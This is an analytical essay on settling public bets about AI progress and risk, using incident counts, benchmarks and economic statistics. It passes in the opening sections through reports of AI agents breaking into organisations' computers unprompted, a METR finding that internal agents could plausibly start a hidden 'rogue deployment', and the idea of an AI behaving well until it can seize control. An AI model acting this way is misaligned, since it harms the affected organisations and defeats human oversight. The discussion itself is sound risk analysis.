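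Reviews that cover several companies are harder for any one of them to steer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing. The concerned side will see this as close to the warning it had been expecting. A sceptic will notice that METR was describing a possibility, and that the deployment it had in mind was minimal.

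### Would a catastrophe show up in advance?

The concerned side has a deeper objection to all four measures, which is that the danger may not show up in them. An AI system that was able to take control, and wanted to, would have good reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, so its record would look the same as a safe system's. On this view, years of falling incident rates would be evidence about ordinary carelessness but not about the risk of catastrophe, and a sceptic could win a bet on them without being shown right about that risk.

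The objection has some force even without concealment. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has an 82 per cent chance of not happening during a ten-year bet (0.98¹⁰), and small accidents need not become more common beforehand.

The usual reply is that there should be warning signs, because many systems should try to deceive people and do it badly before any system can deceive everybody. Developers train many models and run them in huge numbers, and it would be surprising if every one of them waited for the perfect moment. The 2026 break-ins partly fit this picture, since investigators could see the models' biased reasoning and reckless actions in the transcripts.

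But the break-ins showed recklessness, and the objection is about concealment. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task. This is only mildly reassuring about hidden danger, because the investigators relied heavily on what the models wrote while working, and models don't write down everything that influences them. Anthropic's risk report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happens, the clumsy attempts might never come, or might come only shortly before the skilled ones.

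Suppose a safe world has a 10 per cent chance of producing an apparent warning sign during the bet. Someone who thinks a dangerous world would produce one 60 per cent of the time should multiply the odds of danger by 6 (60 ÷ 10) after a warning, and the odds of safety by 2.25 (90 ÷ 40) after a quiet period. Someone who thinks the danger would stay hidden, with the chance of a warning still 10 per cent, gets a factor of 1 in both cases and has no reason to bet.

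A person who believes the danger from AI would be invisible can't also cite the 2026 break-ins as strong evidence for it. A sceptic who relies on warning signs has to say beforehand what one would look like, and then accept it when it comes. The concerned participants in the 2023 study of cruxes said a few quiet years would reassure them somewhat, so they evidently did not think the danger was wholly invisible. The objection rules out a bet only for people who think it would be, and there may be fairly few of them.

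### Which measures survive

Raw counts of flaws and of self-reported incidents are a poor basis for a bet, because they can rise as easily from better detection as from greater danger. Company risk levels are worse, because the company that defines them has a stake in them, and they change too rarely and too vaguely to form an index.

Harms that the victim can confirm are a better basis for a bet. Bettors could count the organisations that confirm an AI system broke into their computers without a human telling it to attack them. The developer can't suppress this count alone, although some victims will never notice the break-in and others will choose not to disclose it. The contract should count break-ins by the date they happened and wait perhaps a year before settling, to include late discoveries like the January incident.

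The numbers would be small, which limits what can be inferred from them. If the true average is four a year, chance alone will produce seven or more in about 11 per cent of years. Raising the severity threshold makes detection more complete but the count even smaller.

A test of misbehaviour can also work if an outside body writes it, keeps it secret and runs the same version on the leading models at the start and end of the bet. It should include scenarios rebuilt from real transcripts, which a model may find harder to tell from ordinary work. The testers should publish an estimate of how often the models recognised the test, and the bettors could agree to cancel this part of the bet if that rate changed by more than a set amount. Such a test measures a condition, so before betting, a sceptic would have to accept that a bad result matters, which Simon never accepted about carbon dioxide.

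Outside reviews are most useful for settling a yes-or-no bet about the reviewer's reasons. For example, the bet could be on whether METR will, by some date, judge the risk from a leading company's models to be low mainly because of alignment and safeguards, when it no longer thinks the models' limited capabilities are enough to keep the risk low. Sceptics who expect developers to solve problems as they arise should think this fairly likely, and most of the concerned side should not. The bet would still depend on how METR words its reviews and on companies continuing to give it access, so the contract would have to say what happens if the reviews stop.

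Averaging harms and conditions into a single index would be a mistake. The concerned side expects that harms may stay low while conditions get worse, and an average would show that as no change. With a separate bet on each, that side could lose the bet on harms and still win the one on conditions.

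## Would economic statistics make a better index?

AI companies train their models for capability tests and write many of the incident reports, so either side of a bet could distrust an index built from test scores and incident counts. Official economic statistics avoid most of this problem. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs and the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates gross domestic product (GDP). Neither agency takes a side in the dispute about AI, and both publish their definitions.

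Economic statistics also have a much longer record than a new AI benchmark, which helps bettors choose a threshold. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2 per cent a year since 1900. At that rate, output per person takes about seven years to grow by 15 per cent, so growth of 15 per cent in a single year would be clearly abnormal.

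Freddie deBoer, a writer sceptical of AI, chose economic statistics for similar reasons when he challenged Alexander to a bet in February 2026. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him calling economic terms "more-or-less objective and measurable". DeBoer complained that people could endlessly reinterpret terms like AGI.

### Seventeen conditions

DeBoer offered to bet $5,000 that AI would not "meaningfully disrupt the economy" within three years. A reader quoted the offer in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten. DeBoer listed 17 conditions and would win only if all of them held on 14 February 2029. Traders on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, have bet on each condition separately in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*. The table gives ten of the conditions, with the implied probability on 19 April 2026 that each would hold.

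| Measure | DeBoer loses if | Chance the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in any one BLS occupational category | down 50% or more | 71% |
| Output per hour worked, outside farming | up over 8% in any year, or over 20% in three | 78% |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | down over 45% | 85% |
| GDP after inflation | down over 30% or up over 35% | 86% |
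| Jobs in professional and business services | down over 35% | 87% |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | below 68% | 87% |
| S&P 500 share index | down over 60% or up over 225% | 87% |
| Unemployment rate | above 18% | 89% |
| Consumer price inflation, yearly average | below −2% or above 18% | 89% |
| Gini coefficient (income inequality, from 0 to 1) | 0.60 or more | 92% |

The other seven cover company profits, the stock market's dependence on its five largest companies, pay in computing jobs, the extra pay that graduates earn, and the distribution of income and wealth.

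Most of these limits are very wide. GDP would have to grow by about 10.5 per cent a year for three years to exceed its upper limit. DeBoer defended the 18 per cent unemployment limit in a comment on Kling's post, noting that the rate had reached 15 per cent only five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set limits that an ordinary catastrophe wouldn't also break. His terms still have this problem, because they have no clause about causes and he could lose the bet through a war or a financial crisis.

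### Alexander's counter-offer

Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes Alexander's reply. He expected AGI in the early 2030s and thought it might take a few more years to affect the economy so deeply. "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game," he wrote. This was a counter-offer, though Precariat Musings describes it as a conditional acceptance. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), the bet was still unsettled on 18 February, and deBoer saw the longer period as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

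That complaint is fair against some people. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had said that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Someone who believed that should have been glad to take deBoer's bet. The complaint is weaker against Alexander, whose published forecasts are slower. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2034. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25 per cent chance that it is under three years and a 50 per cent chance that it is under ten.

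If the two estimates are independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of under three years is about 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25), and even then AI might not reach half the jobs until 2030. Smaller job losses would be enough to beat deBoer, so 6 per cent isn't Alexander's chance of winning the original bet, but it explains why he wanted more time.

Unless the two men rescaled the limits, the extra seven years could also have let Alexander win in 2036 with no help from AI, a problem neither seems to have discussed. Over ten years, GDP would pass deBoer's upper limit if it grew by slightly more than 3 per cent a year. The S&P 500 would pass its limit at 12.5 per cent a year, which would be strong for a decade but not unheard of. If the 20 per cent cap on productivity growth applied to the whole ten years, growth of 1.8 per cent a year would be enough.

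### When every condition must hold

Brundage can miss two of his ten tasks and still beat Marcus, but deBoer can't miss any of his conditions. If the 17 conditions were independent and each had a 3 per cent chance of failing, then:

Chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.97¹⁷ = 40 per cent

If each of these upheavals had a 4 per cent chance of happening, DeBoer would have about an even chance of winning the bet. He could be right that each one is very unlikely and still be wrong to offer even money.

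Economic measures aren't independent, though. In a deep slump, unemployment rises while output, share prices and office jobs all fall. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* is a separate market on all 17 conditions together, and its price on 23 February 2026 was 61 per cent. If the conditions were independent, that price should have been only 8 per cent, the product of the 17 separate prices. If the prices are consistent with each other, the combined price can't be higher than 71 per cent, the price of the least likely condition, and it would reach that figure only if no other condition could fail unless that one did. The actual price was much closer to 71 per cent than to 8 per cent.

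The chances of failure implied by the separate prices of the 17 conditions add up to 2.3, so traders expected 2.3 failures on average. They gave a 39 per cent chance that at least one condition would fail. If deBoer loses, he should therefore lose on about six conditions at once (2.3 ÷ 0.39). On this reading, the traders expected either an economy within all of deBoer's limits or a general upheaval.

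However, the traders may have overpriced the unlikely failures. An 8 per cent chance that the Gini coefficient reaches 0.60 within three years is hard to believe, and one trader thought that none of the conditions, except perhaps the one about occupations, had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Few people will tie up even play money for three years to move a price from 92 per cent to 99. With 15 of the 17 conditions practically certain to hold, the other two, on occupations and productivity, would give a combined price of 55 per cent if they were independent (0.71 × 0.78) and at most 71 per cent if they were correlated. The actual combined price of 61 per cent falls within that range. The prices therefore rule out 17 independent conditions with the stated chances, but they can't show how strongly the conditions are linked. The gap between the dates matters less, since Manifold had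 the same two lowest prices on 8 March.

### The weakest condition

The condition that no BLS occupational category will lose half its jobs is the most likely to fail, partly because deBoer didn't define "category". The official classification has 23 major groups, such as sales or construction, divided into more than 800 detailed occupations. One Manifold trader assumed that he meant the major groups. Another replied that the BLS manual uses "category" for the detailed occupations, and pointed to interpreters and translators as an occupation already very exposed to AI. Kling thought the condition rash because a small occupation might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 without anyone else noticing.

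If each category independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of halving in three years, the chance that at least one would halve would be 2 per cent with the 23 major groups and 55 per cent with 800 occupations.

A change in the official definitions could also make the condition unreliable. One trader noted that jobs in healthcare support rose by 88 per cent between 2014 and 2024, when the BLS had projected 23 per cent. Part of that rise came from a revised classification that moved personal care aides into the group from another, which then showed a fall in jobs even though the aides were still employed.

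Publication delays are a problem too. The BLS's main survey of detailed occupations describes the month of May, and the agency publishes it the following spring, so on 14 February 2029 the newest figures would normally be for May 2027. Official income statistics for 2028 wouldn't appear until September 2029. DeBoer's terms give the day on which the conditions must be true, but not which data release decides whether they are.

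These faults are easy to fix. The contract could use only the major groups, or ignore occupations with fewer than a million workers, and wait a year for the data. It could also make deBoer lose only if two or more conditions failed, which would cut his chance of losing in the 3 per cent example from 40 per cent to 9 per cent. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in which two of three conditions must be met, so trouble at one company can't decide the bet.

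### Fifteen per cent in a year

A bet agreed in August 2026 uses a single statistic, US GDP per head after inflation. It began as an exchange between Moll, who doubts that growth will explode soon, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that the figure will rise by at least 15 per cent within a single year, by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't.

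The implied probability is 20 per cent. Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, wrote on Marginal Revolution that he didn't think either side was bullshitting and that he would side with Moll.

The bettors measure growth from an earlier peak instead of from the same quarter a year before:

Growth = GDP per head in the quarter ÷ highest GDP per head in any quarter up to a year earlier − 1

Under this rule, a recovery from a recession doesn't count as an explosion. If GDP per head fell from 100 to 80 and climbed back to 96 a year later, ordinary annual growth would be 20 per cent, but the economy would still be 4 per cent below its peak. The rule could also make MacAskill's side lose when it deserved to win. If AI first caused a crash from 100 to 80 and then a boom to 112 within a year, GDP per head would have grown by 40 per cent but would be only 12 per cent above the old peak.

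Under another clause, only humans count as heads. Without it, if statisticians ever added a billion AI workers to a population of 340 million people, GDP per head would drop by three-quarters, however fast the economy was growing. Even with the clause, the fast-growth side would win if a disaster killed a seventh of the population while machines kept total output steady, because GDP per head would rise by nearly 17 per cent.

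The BEA revises its estimates for years, so the terms specify which ones count. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. The other side wins if none does, up to and including the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, due in early 2034. If a result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the bettors wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides the bet. A large error could still determine the winner, since a first estimate of 16 per cent would settle the bet even if the BEA later cut it to 14. But nobody will have to argue over which data series to use, as people still can with the 1990 price of chromium.

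### Feast or famine

The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, chose a broader measure. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky gets $5,000 if the world's annual output after inflation is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, in any year up to 2044. Otherwise Caplan gets $1,000. The implied probability of Karnofsky winning is 17 per cent. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of about 7 per cent a year, which is lower than 15 per cent but has to last much longer.

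Karnofsky expects AI to change the economy drastically but isn't sure whether for better or worse, so the bet covers both outcomes. It gives up the main advantage of official statistics, because Caplan himself judges what output was "conceptually, as opposed to officially". He promises to count production that statisticians might miss, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. This measure could still work in a very strange world, but Karnofsky has to trust Caplan to apply it.

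### Why growth can lag behind ability

A bet on economic statistics is a poor test of what AI can do, because Moll, betting against rapid growth, could win even if AI could do almost anything. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. Anthropic's Amodei, by contrast, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year.

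Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese version of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains the lag with the idea of "weak links". Producing something takes many tasks that depend on one another, so the slowest ones limit the whole. In the simplest version, where every task is essential and workers can move freely between tasks:

Total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

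Here *s* is the share of the work that AI takes over and *k* is how many times faster AI does it. If AI does half of the work 100 times faster, total output only doubles, because people still do the other half at the old speed. Spread over 20 years, a doubling adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. If AI does 90 per cent of the work at that speed, output rises ninefold. Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. He thinks growth might eventually exceed 5 per cent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, but that this could take decades.

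Fast growth is still possible on this view. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three scenarios up to 2030. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and by then AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even this might not break deBoer's limit on unemployment, which applies to all workers and to an earlier date. In the middle scenario, AI raises GDP by 8 per cent by 2030 and cuts cognitive employment by 4 per cent. These changes would matter a great deal to the people affected but are far within his limits.

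A smaller threshold for job losses would detect change sooner. In a comment on Alexander's June post on Astral Codex Ten, a reader suggested betting on whether knowledge-work employment would fall 10 per cent by around 2030, reasoning that job losses would start slowly and then speed up. A 10 per cent fall is well beyond the middle scenario's 4 per cent but doesn't require an economic collapse. The bet would still need a rule for recessions, which can destroy office jobs without any AI.

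### Growth and danger

The bigger problem is that people can expect either growth or catastrophe without the other. Barnett, who lost his bet against fast progress on benchmarks, has since bet that world output or energy use will exceed its previous peak by 30 per cent in some year before 2043. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* (Bet On It) describes him as an optimist about AI. Yglesias's *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) reports that most of the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety has been bullish, such as buying shares in Nvidia. People who disagree completely about extinction could therefore take the same side of a bet on growth.

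Growth bets such as Moll's are much better suited to settling a different argument, between AI researchers who expect explosive economic growth and economists who don't. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

Growth may also come too late to serve as a warning, since a dangerous system could exist in a laboratory while unemployment was still at 5 per cent. Alexander thinks AI will probably surpass the best human experts in most fields before ordinary businesses have finished adopting AGI. His median estimates are four years from AGI to surpassing the experts and ten years from AGI to AI taking over half of knowledge work. He also gives a median of ten years from AGI to the point at which humans could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate them, so on his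 estimates AI is about as likely to take over half of knowledge work after that point as before it.

A bet on growth can still provide some evidence about risk. Someone might start with a 20 per cent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They might also think that 15 per cent growth by 2033 has a 25 per cent chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 15 per cent chance if it isn't. Seeing that growth should raise their estimate of catastrophe to 29 per cent, and not seeing it should lower their estimate to 18 per cent.

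If MacAskill's side wins, the concerned side will say that machines can now run much of the economy, which removes one reason to think they could never take control of it. A sceptic about catastrophe can answer, as Simon probably would have, that Americans have become 15 per cent richer in a year without a catastrophe. Sceptics like deBoer, who doubt that AI will transform anything, would have to concede the most.

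If deBoer's conditions all hold, he can correctly say that the people who predicted mass unemployment by 2027 were wrong. Kling gave him about a 60 per cent chance of winning, but thought that many or all of his limits would be broken within six or eight years, in which case scepticism would still have been the wrong position. If Moll wins in 2034, he will have good evidence that the economy adopts new technology slowly, but not that the technology is weak or safe. He already thinks AI's abilities are exploding, so he could win while agreeing with the concerned side about how powerful AI has become.

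## What would take the place of inflation adjustment?

MacAskill and Moll's bet uses GDP per head after inflation because neither side thinks higher prices or a larger population would count as explosive growth. Simon and Ehrlich adjusted only for consumer prices, and that adjustment produced nearly all of Simon's winnings. AI measures need adjustments too, but the concerned and sceptical sides may disagree about what to adjust for.

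### The metals bet without the adjustment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2021) puts US consumer prices at 84.0 in September 1980 and 132.7 in September 1990. The ratio is 1.58, so Ehrlich's $1,000 of metals had to be worth $1,580 in 1990 to keep pace with inflation. Ehrlich paid the $576 shortfall, so the metals were worth about $1,004.

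Without the adjustment, the bet would have been close to a draw, with Simon owing Ehrlich about $4, but that figure is too small to trust. If the bettors used the October price index instead of September's, the metals were worth $998 and Simon would have won $2. Published prices for the five metals add up to roughly $950, which would have won him about $50. Before adjustment, copper and nickel prices rose, while those of tin, tungsten and probably chromium fell. By any of these estimates, the adjustment accounts for more than $500 of the $576 Simon won.

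This calculation treats the cheque as 1990 dollars, which fits the 36 per cent real fall given in Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*. The more common but less likely reading is that real prices fell by 57.6 per cent. In that case, the metals would have been worth $670 in 1990 dollars, and Simon would have won $330 without the adjustment.

An unadjusted bet would have depended heavily on US monetary policy. The Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026) shows that average prices rose by 13.5 per cent in 1980 but by 3.2 per cent in 1983. If inflation had stayed at 13.5 per cent for ten years, consumer prices would have risen to about 3.5 times their starting level. With the same real fall in metal prices, the basket would have been worth about $2,250. Ehrlich would have won $1,250 even though metals had become more than a third cheaper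 relative to other goods.

The Idaho table copies the federal series, but it lists February 1983 as 22.0 where the Bureau of Labor Statistics has 97.9. In a bet that ended that month, the error would have made every metal's inflation-adjusted price look more than four times as high as it was, so a contract should name the original source.

Simon and Ehrlich also used consumer prices to set the size of the cheque. The metals had lost $365 in 1980 dollars, and Ehrlich paid the equivalent in 1990 dollars. If he had sent $365 instead, Simon would still have won, but the money would have bought only as much as $231 did in 1980. AI bettors can adjust their stakes for inflation in the same way, whatever they decide about the index itself. With 3 per cent inflation for ten years, a $1,000 stake would have to grow to $1,344 to keep its value. Raising both stakes by the same factor doesn't change the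 winner or the implied probability.

### Choosing a deflator

A deflator is meant to remove a change that both sides agree is irrelevant to the bet. If they disagree about whether the change is relevant, choosing the deflator decides part of their dispute before the bet begins.

Even metal prices have more than one possible deflator. Human Progress, a website sympathetic to Simon, prefers *time prices*, which measure how long someone must work to buy a given amount of metal. It reports that for blue-collar workers, the five metals became on average 546 per cent more abundant between 1900 and 2022, so an hour's work bought about six and a half times as much. But Our World in Data, which adjusts for consumer prices, found that the metals cost about the same now as in 1900.

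These findings are compatible because a consumer price index compares metals with other goods, while a time price compares them with labour. Simon thought of scarcity as what people must give up to get something, which is a reason to use time prices. Ehrlich could have objected that if wages grow 2 per cent a year faster than prices, a metal that keeps pace with inflation takes 18 per cent fewer hours of work to buy after a decade. This would give Simon a large advantage that had nothing to do with metals. Simon might have replied that human ingenuity makes wages grow, and that this was his point. More data could not have settled this disagreement, because it would have been about the purpose of the bet.

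### Spending on computing

AI developers can often get higher scores by paying for more computing power. They can build a larger model, let a model reason for longer, or let it try several times. A sceptic who thinks companies are buying progress with money that will run out has good reason to adjust scores for this spending. Someone worried about danger may not want to, because a model that can help design a weapon for $1 million is dangerous even if $1 million is a lot to pay.

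Dividing the score by the cost works badly. If the best model scores 50 per cent on a test for $1,000, and a later one scores 80 per cent for $8,000, the score per dollar has fallen by 80 per cent even though the later model can do more. A model that scores 10 per cent for one cent would rank above both on this measure.

Bettors would do better to fix the score and measure the cost of reaching it. If a score of 50 per cent costs $1,000 at the base date and $50 at the payoff date, the price of that ability has fallen by 95 per cent. This price is much more like that of a pound of tin, and bettors could use it in the 1980 formula unchanged. However, it measures only how cheap an old ability has become, so a bet on new abilities would need a separate measure.

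A model's size matters as well as its score. Willison (2026) points out that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. That was one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many. This result would not have counted in a bet on the highest score, but a bet on the cost of reaching 50 points might have paid out on it. Size is only a rough guide to cost, though, because a small model may write much longer answers.

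The price of computing also changes. In the example above, the cost of a score of 50 per cent fell by a factor of 20. If computing became four times cheaper over the same period, better models account for only a factor of five. Barnett and Besiroglu's billion-dollar training run also depended on the rental price of computing. Bettors who care only about better models could count arithmetic operations instead of dollars. If they use dollars, they should save the cost figures at the base date. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of running its index partly from live measurements of how often a provider can reuse earlier processing, so its figure for an old model can change after the test.

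### Limits on tools, attempts and money

Bettors can avoid some of this arithmetic by fixing the conditions of the test in advance, especially the number of attempts. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it will solve about 83 per cent of the problems at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). If the contract doesn't limit attempts, bettors could count that difference as progress.

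Artificial Analysis already sets many such limits. On HLE-Diamond, a revised version of the hard academic exam *Humanity's Last Exam*, a model gets one attempt at each question and no tools. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, it gets up to 500 turns but no internet access. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business apps, it gets 50 turns. But Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, and that limit differs between models and may grow. Part of a rise in the index could therefore come from longer and more expensive answers. A bettor who wants to exclude this needs a spending limit for each task.

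The contract also has to define what counts as a model. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 first on the original exam, with 55.5 per cent, but that entry uses Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The next entry, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, scored 54.9 per cent. If the contract excluded combined models, Claude Opus 5 would rank first and the best score would be 0.6 percentage points lower.

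Fixed limits become less suitable as models improve, because a model's ability to work on a project for a week will barely affect its score if it has to stop after 50 turns. Bettors could test every model at two spending limits, perhaps $1 and $100 per task. If scores rise at both limits, models have become better at a given price. If scores rise only at $100, models have become better at using a large budget, which may matter more to someone worried about what a company or government could do with AI.

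### Incidents per use

More use of AI will usually mean more incidents, even if the models are no more dangerous. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of uses corrects for this, though it doesn't correct for investigators getting better at finding incidents. The correction can also reverse the winner:

| | Base date | Payoff date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 | tripled |
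| Uses | 1 billion | 5 billion | up fivefold |
| Incidents per million uses | 0.10 | 0.06 | down 40% |

Under the metals formula with a $1,000 stake, the concerned side would win $2,000 on the total and lose $400 on the rate.

The rate of incidents per use is the better test of a sceptic's claim that developers fix problems as they appear, much as people judge cars by deaths per mile driven. The total number of incidents matters more to someone who worries about how much damage AI does. If the rate falls by 40 per cent while use grows fivefold, the total triples, and so does the harm if the average incident is as bad as before. Likewise, if any single use could start a disaster and the chance per use also falls by 40 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year becomes almost 3 per cent.

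A sceptic can reply that the benefits of AI have also grown with use, so people get more good for each unit of harm. This is reasonable for ordinary accidents, which societies accept from many useful machines, but much less convincing for extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

The rate can also hide the incidents that worry the concerned side most. A company might run its most dangerous model internally, where few people use it. One serious break-in by that model would barely change a rate calculated from five billion public uses. An index of incidents should either count such cases separately or divide them by the company's internal use.

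Bettors also have to define a use, since a short chat and an hour of independent work expose people to very different risks. Suppose AI agents carry out a million six-minute tasks in one year and cause 10 incidents. A few years later, they carry out a million one-hour tasks in a year and cause 50. The rate per task has risen fivefold, but the rate per hour of AI work has halved. Hours are probably the fairer unit for agents, although a faster model can take more actions in an hour. Outsiders would have to rely on AI companies for the number of tasks or hours.

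If the two sides can't agree on a denominator, they could bet on the rate and the total separately. In the table's example, each side would win one bet, and onlookers would learn that AI had become safer per use while causing more incidents in total.

### Linking an old test to a new one

Even metal prices can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the metal. In the caesium chapter of *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010*, William Brooks warns that the prices may not be comparable from year to year. Someone who bet on caesium without reading the notes would have seen the listed price rise 56-fold, from $0.69 a gram in 1991 to $38.50 in 1992. The price up to 1991 was for buyers of at least a pound, while the price from 1992 was for a one-gram ampoule.

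AI indexes have similar breaks. The leading models scored up to 50 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

Statisticians deal with a break like this by *linking*, which means measuring the same things on the old and new scales at the same time. For AI tests, the bettors would run the same models on both versions on a chosen switch date. Using log-odds, they would then add two gains:

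Total gain = gain on the old test up to the switch + gain on the new test after the switch

The difference in difficulty between the tests drops out, because the formula never compares a score on one with a score on the other.

HLE is a good case for linking because it has changed several times. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a revision in April 2025 that fixed the exam at 2,500 questions. The organisers removed errors reported by the public and questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. Models scored about the same on the new version as on the old. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the two were equally hard, because models got most of the questions wrong at the time, and weak models can score the same on two exams even when stronger models would find one harder.

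Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes another version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, which the Center for AI Safety updated in September 2026. This version corrects more questions and replaces some easy ones with harder ones. It is meant for researchers to use once models reach the original exam's *noise ceiling*, the score beyond which errors in the exam hide further improvement. If 10 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a model that knows everything will score only about 90 per cent. Correcting the answers would raise its score to 100 per cent even though the model hadn't changed.

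Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its index instead of the original exam. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. A bet that began on HLE and ended on HLE-Diamond would need to link the two sets of scores. Suppose the best model scored 20 per cent on HLE at the base date, and the best model at the switch scored 55 per cent on HLE and 40 per cent on HLE-Diamond. At the payoff date, a newer model scored 70 per cent on HLE-Diamond. In log-odds, the gains are 1.59 on the old exam and 1.25 on the new one. Their total, 2.84, is equivalent to a rise from 20 to 81 per cent on the original HLE. If the bet's threshold was 75 per cent on HLE, the side betting on progress would win with the linked score, but would lose if the bettors used the final HLE-Diamond score of 70 per cent.

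The outcome also depends on which models the bettors use for the link. If another model also scored 55 per cent on HLE but 50 per cent on HLE-Diamond, a link based on that model would make the final result equivalent to only 74 per cent, and the other side would win. The bettors should average the results from several models made by different companies. They should name the models, or a rule for choosing them, before anyone has seen the scores.

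Changes in grading need the same treatment. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) improved the grading of some of its tests, which raised scores slightly. Bettors could keep each model's original answers and grade them again under the new rules. A link between the two exams is harder to repair if it comes too late. Once the leading models have all reached the old exam's noise ceiling, their scores on it no longer show which is better, so the bettors should run both exams while the best scores on the old one are still well below that ceiling.

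## How long should the bet run, and when should it start?

The longer a bet on AI runs, the more tests will saturate and have to be linked to new ones, which is a reason to keep the term short. But the history of metal prices is a reason for a long term, because Ehrlich would have won the same bet on many other dates, even though Simon won comfortably in 1990.

### The metals wager on other dates

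Kiel and colleagues replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. They took yearly prices of the five metals from the United States Geological Survey and adjusted them for consumer price inflation. For each of the 99 starting years, they assumed someone bought an equal dollar amount of each metal and held it for ten years. Simon would have won 38.4 per cent of these bets, and Ehrlich would have gained 12.8 per cent on average. The real bet was among Ehrlich's 15 worst periods, and the last period, 1998 to 2008, was his best. A 25-year term would have helped Simon very little, since Ehrlich would still have won 59.5 per cent of the time.

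One period can change the average a lot. An earlier version of the paper stopped at 2007 and gave Ehrlich an average gain of 10.5 per cent over 98 periods. Adding the period from 1998 to 2008 raised the average to 12.8 per cent, so the basket must have more than tripled in real value over those ten years. The economist David Henderson recalls on Econlib that he offered Paul Krugman a version of Simon's bet in 1997, but Krugman didn't respond. Henderson might have lost a lot of money if Krugman had accepted.

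The 99 bets are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years. Only ten periods fit between 1900 and 2008 without overlapping, and a fair coin tossed ten times gives six or more heads 38 per cent of the time. The metals formula also favours Ehrlich. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, the average ratio of new price to old is 1.25, so a basket of volatile metals tends to show a gain even if none of them has a trend. This may partly explain why Our World in Data, which scored each metal separately from decade to decade, found a roughly even split. Kiel and colleagues have shown that Simon's win depended heavily on its timing, but not that metals were becoming scarcer.

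Pooley and Tupy repeated the exercise up to 2019 with prices measured in hours of work, and Simon won 54.2 per cent of the periods. They also report that the 1980 contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war at the end. Leaving out war years raised Simon's share to 69.9 per cent. That figure deserves less weight because they counted the War on Terror as a war. It overlapped with the commodity boom of the 2000s, so excluding those years probably removed many of Ehrlich's best periods.

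Extending the original bet also changes the result. The investor Jeremy Grantham argued in GMO's *Resource Limitations 2* (2011) that ten years was an unsatisfactory test and that Ehrlich would have won by 2011 on every metal except tin. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) gives results for earlier and later dates.

| End of the bet | Metals dearer than in 1980, after inflation | Source |
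|---|---|---|
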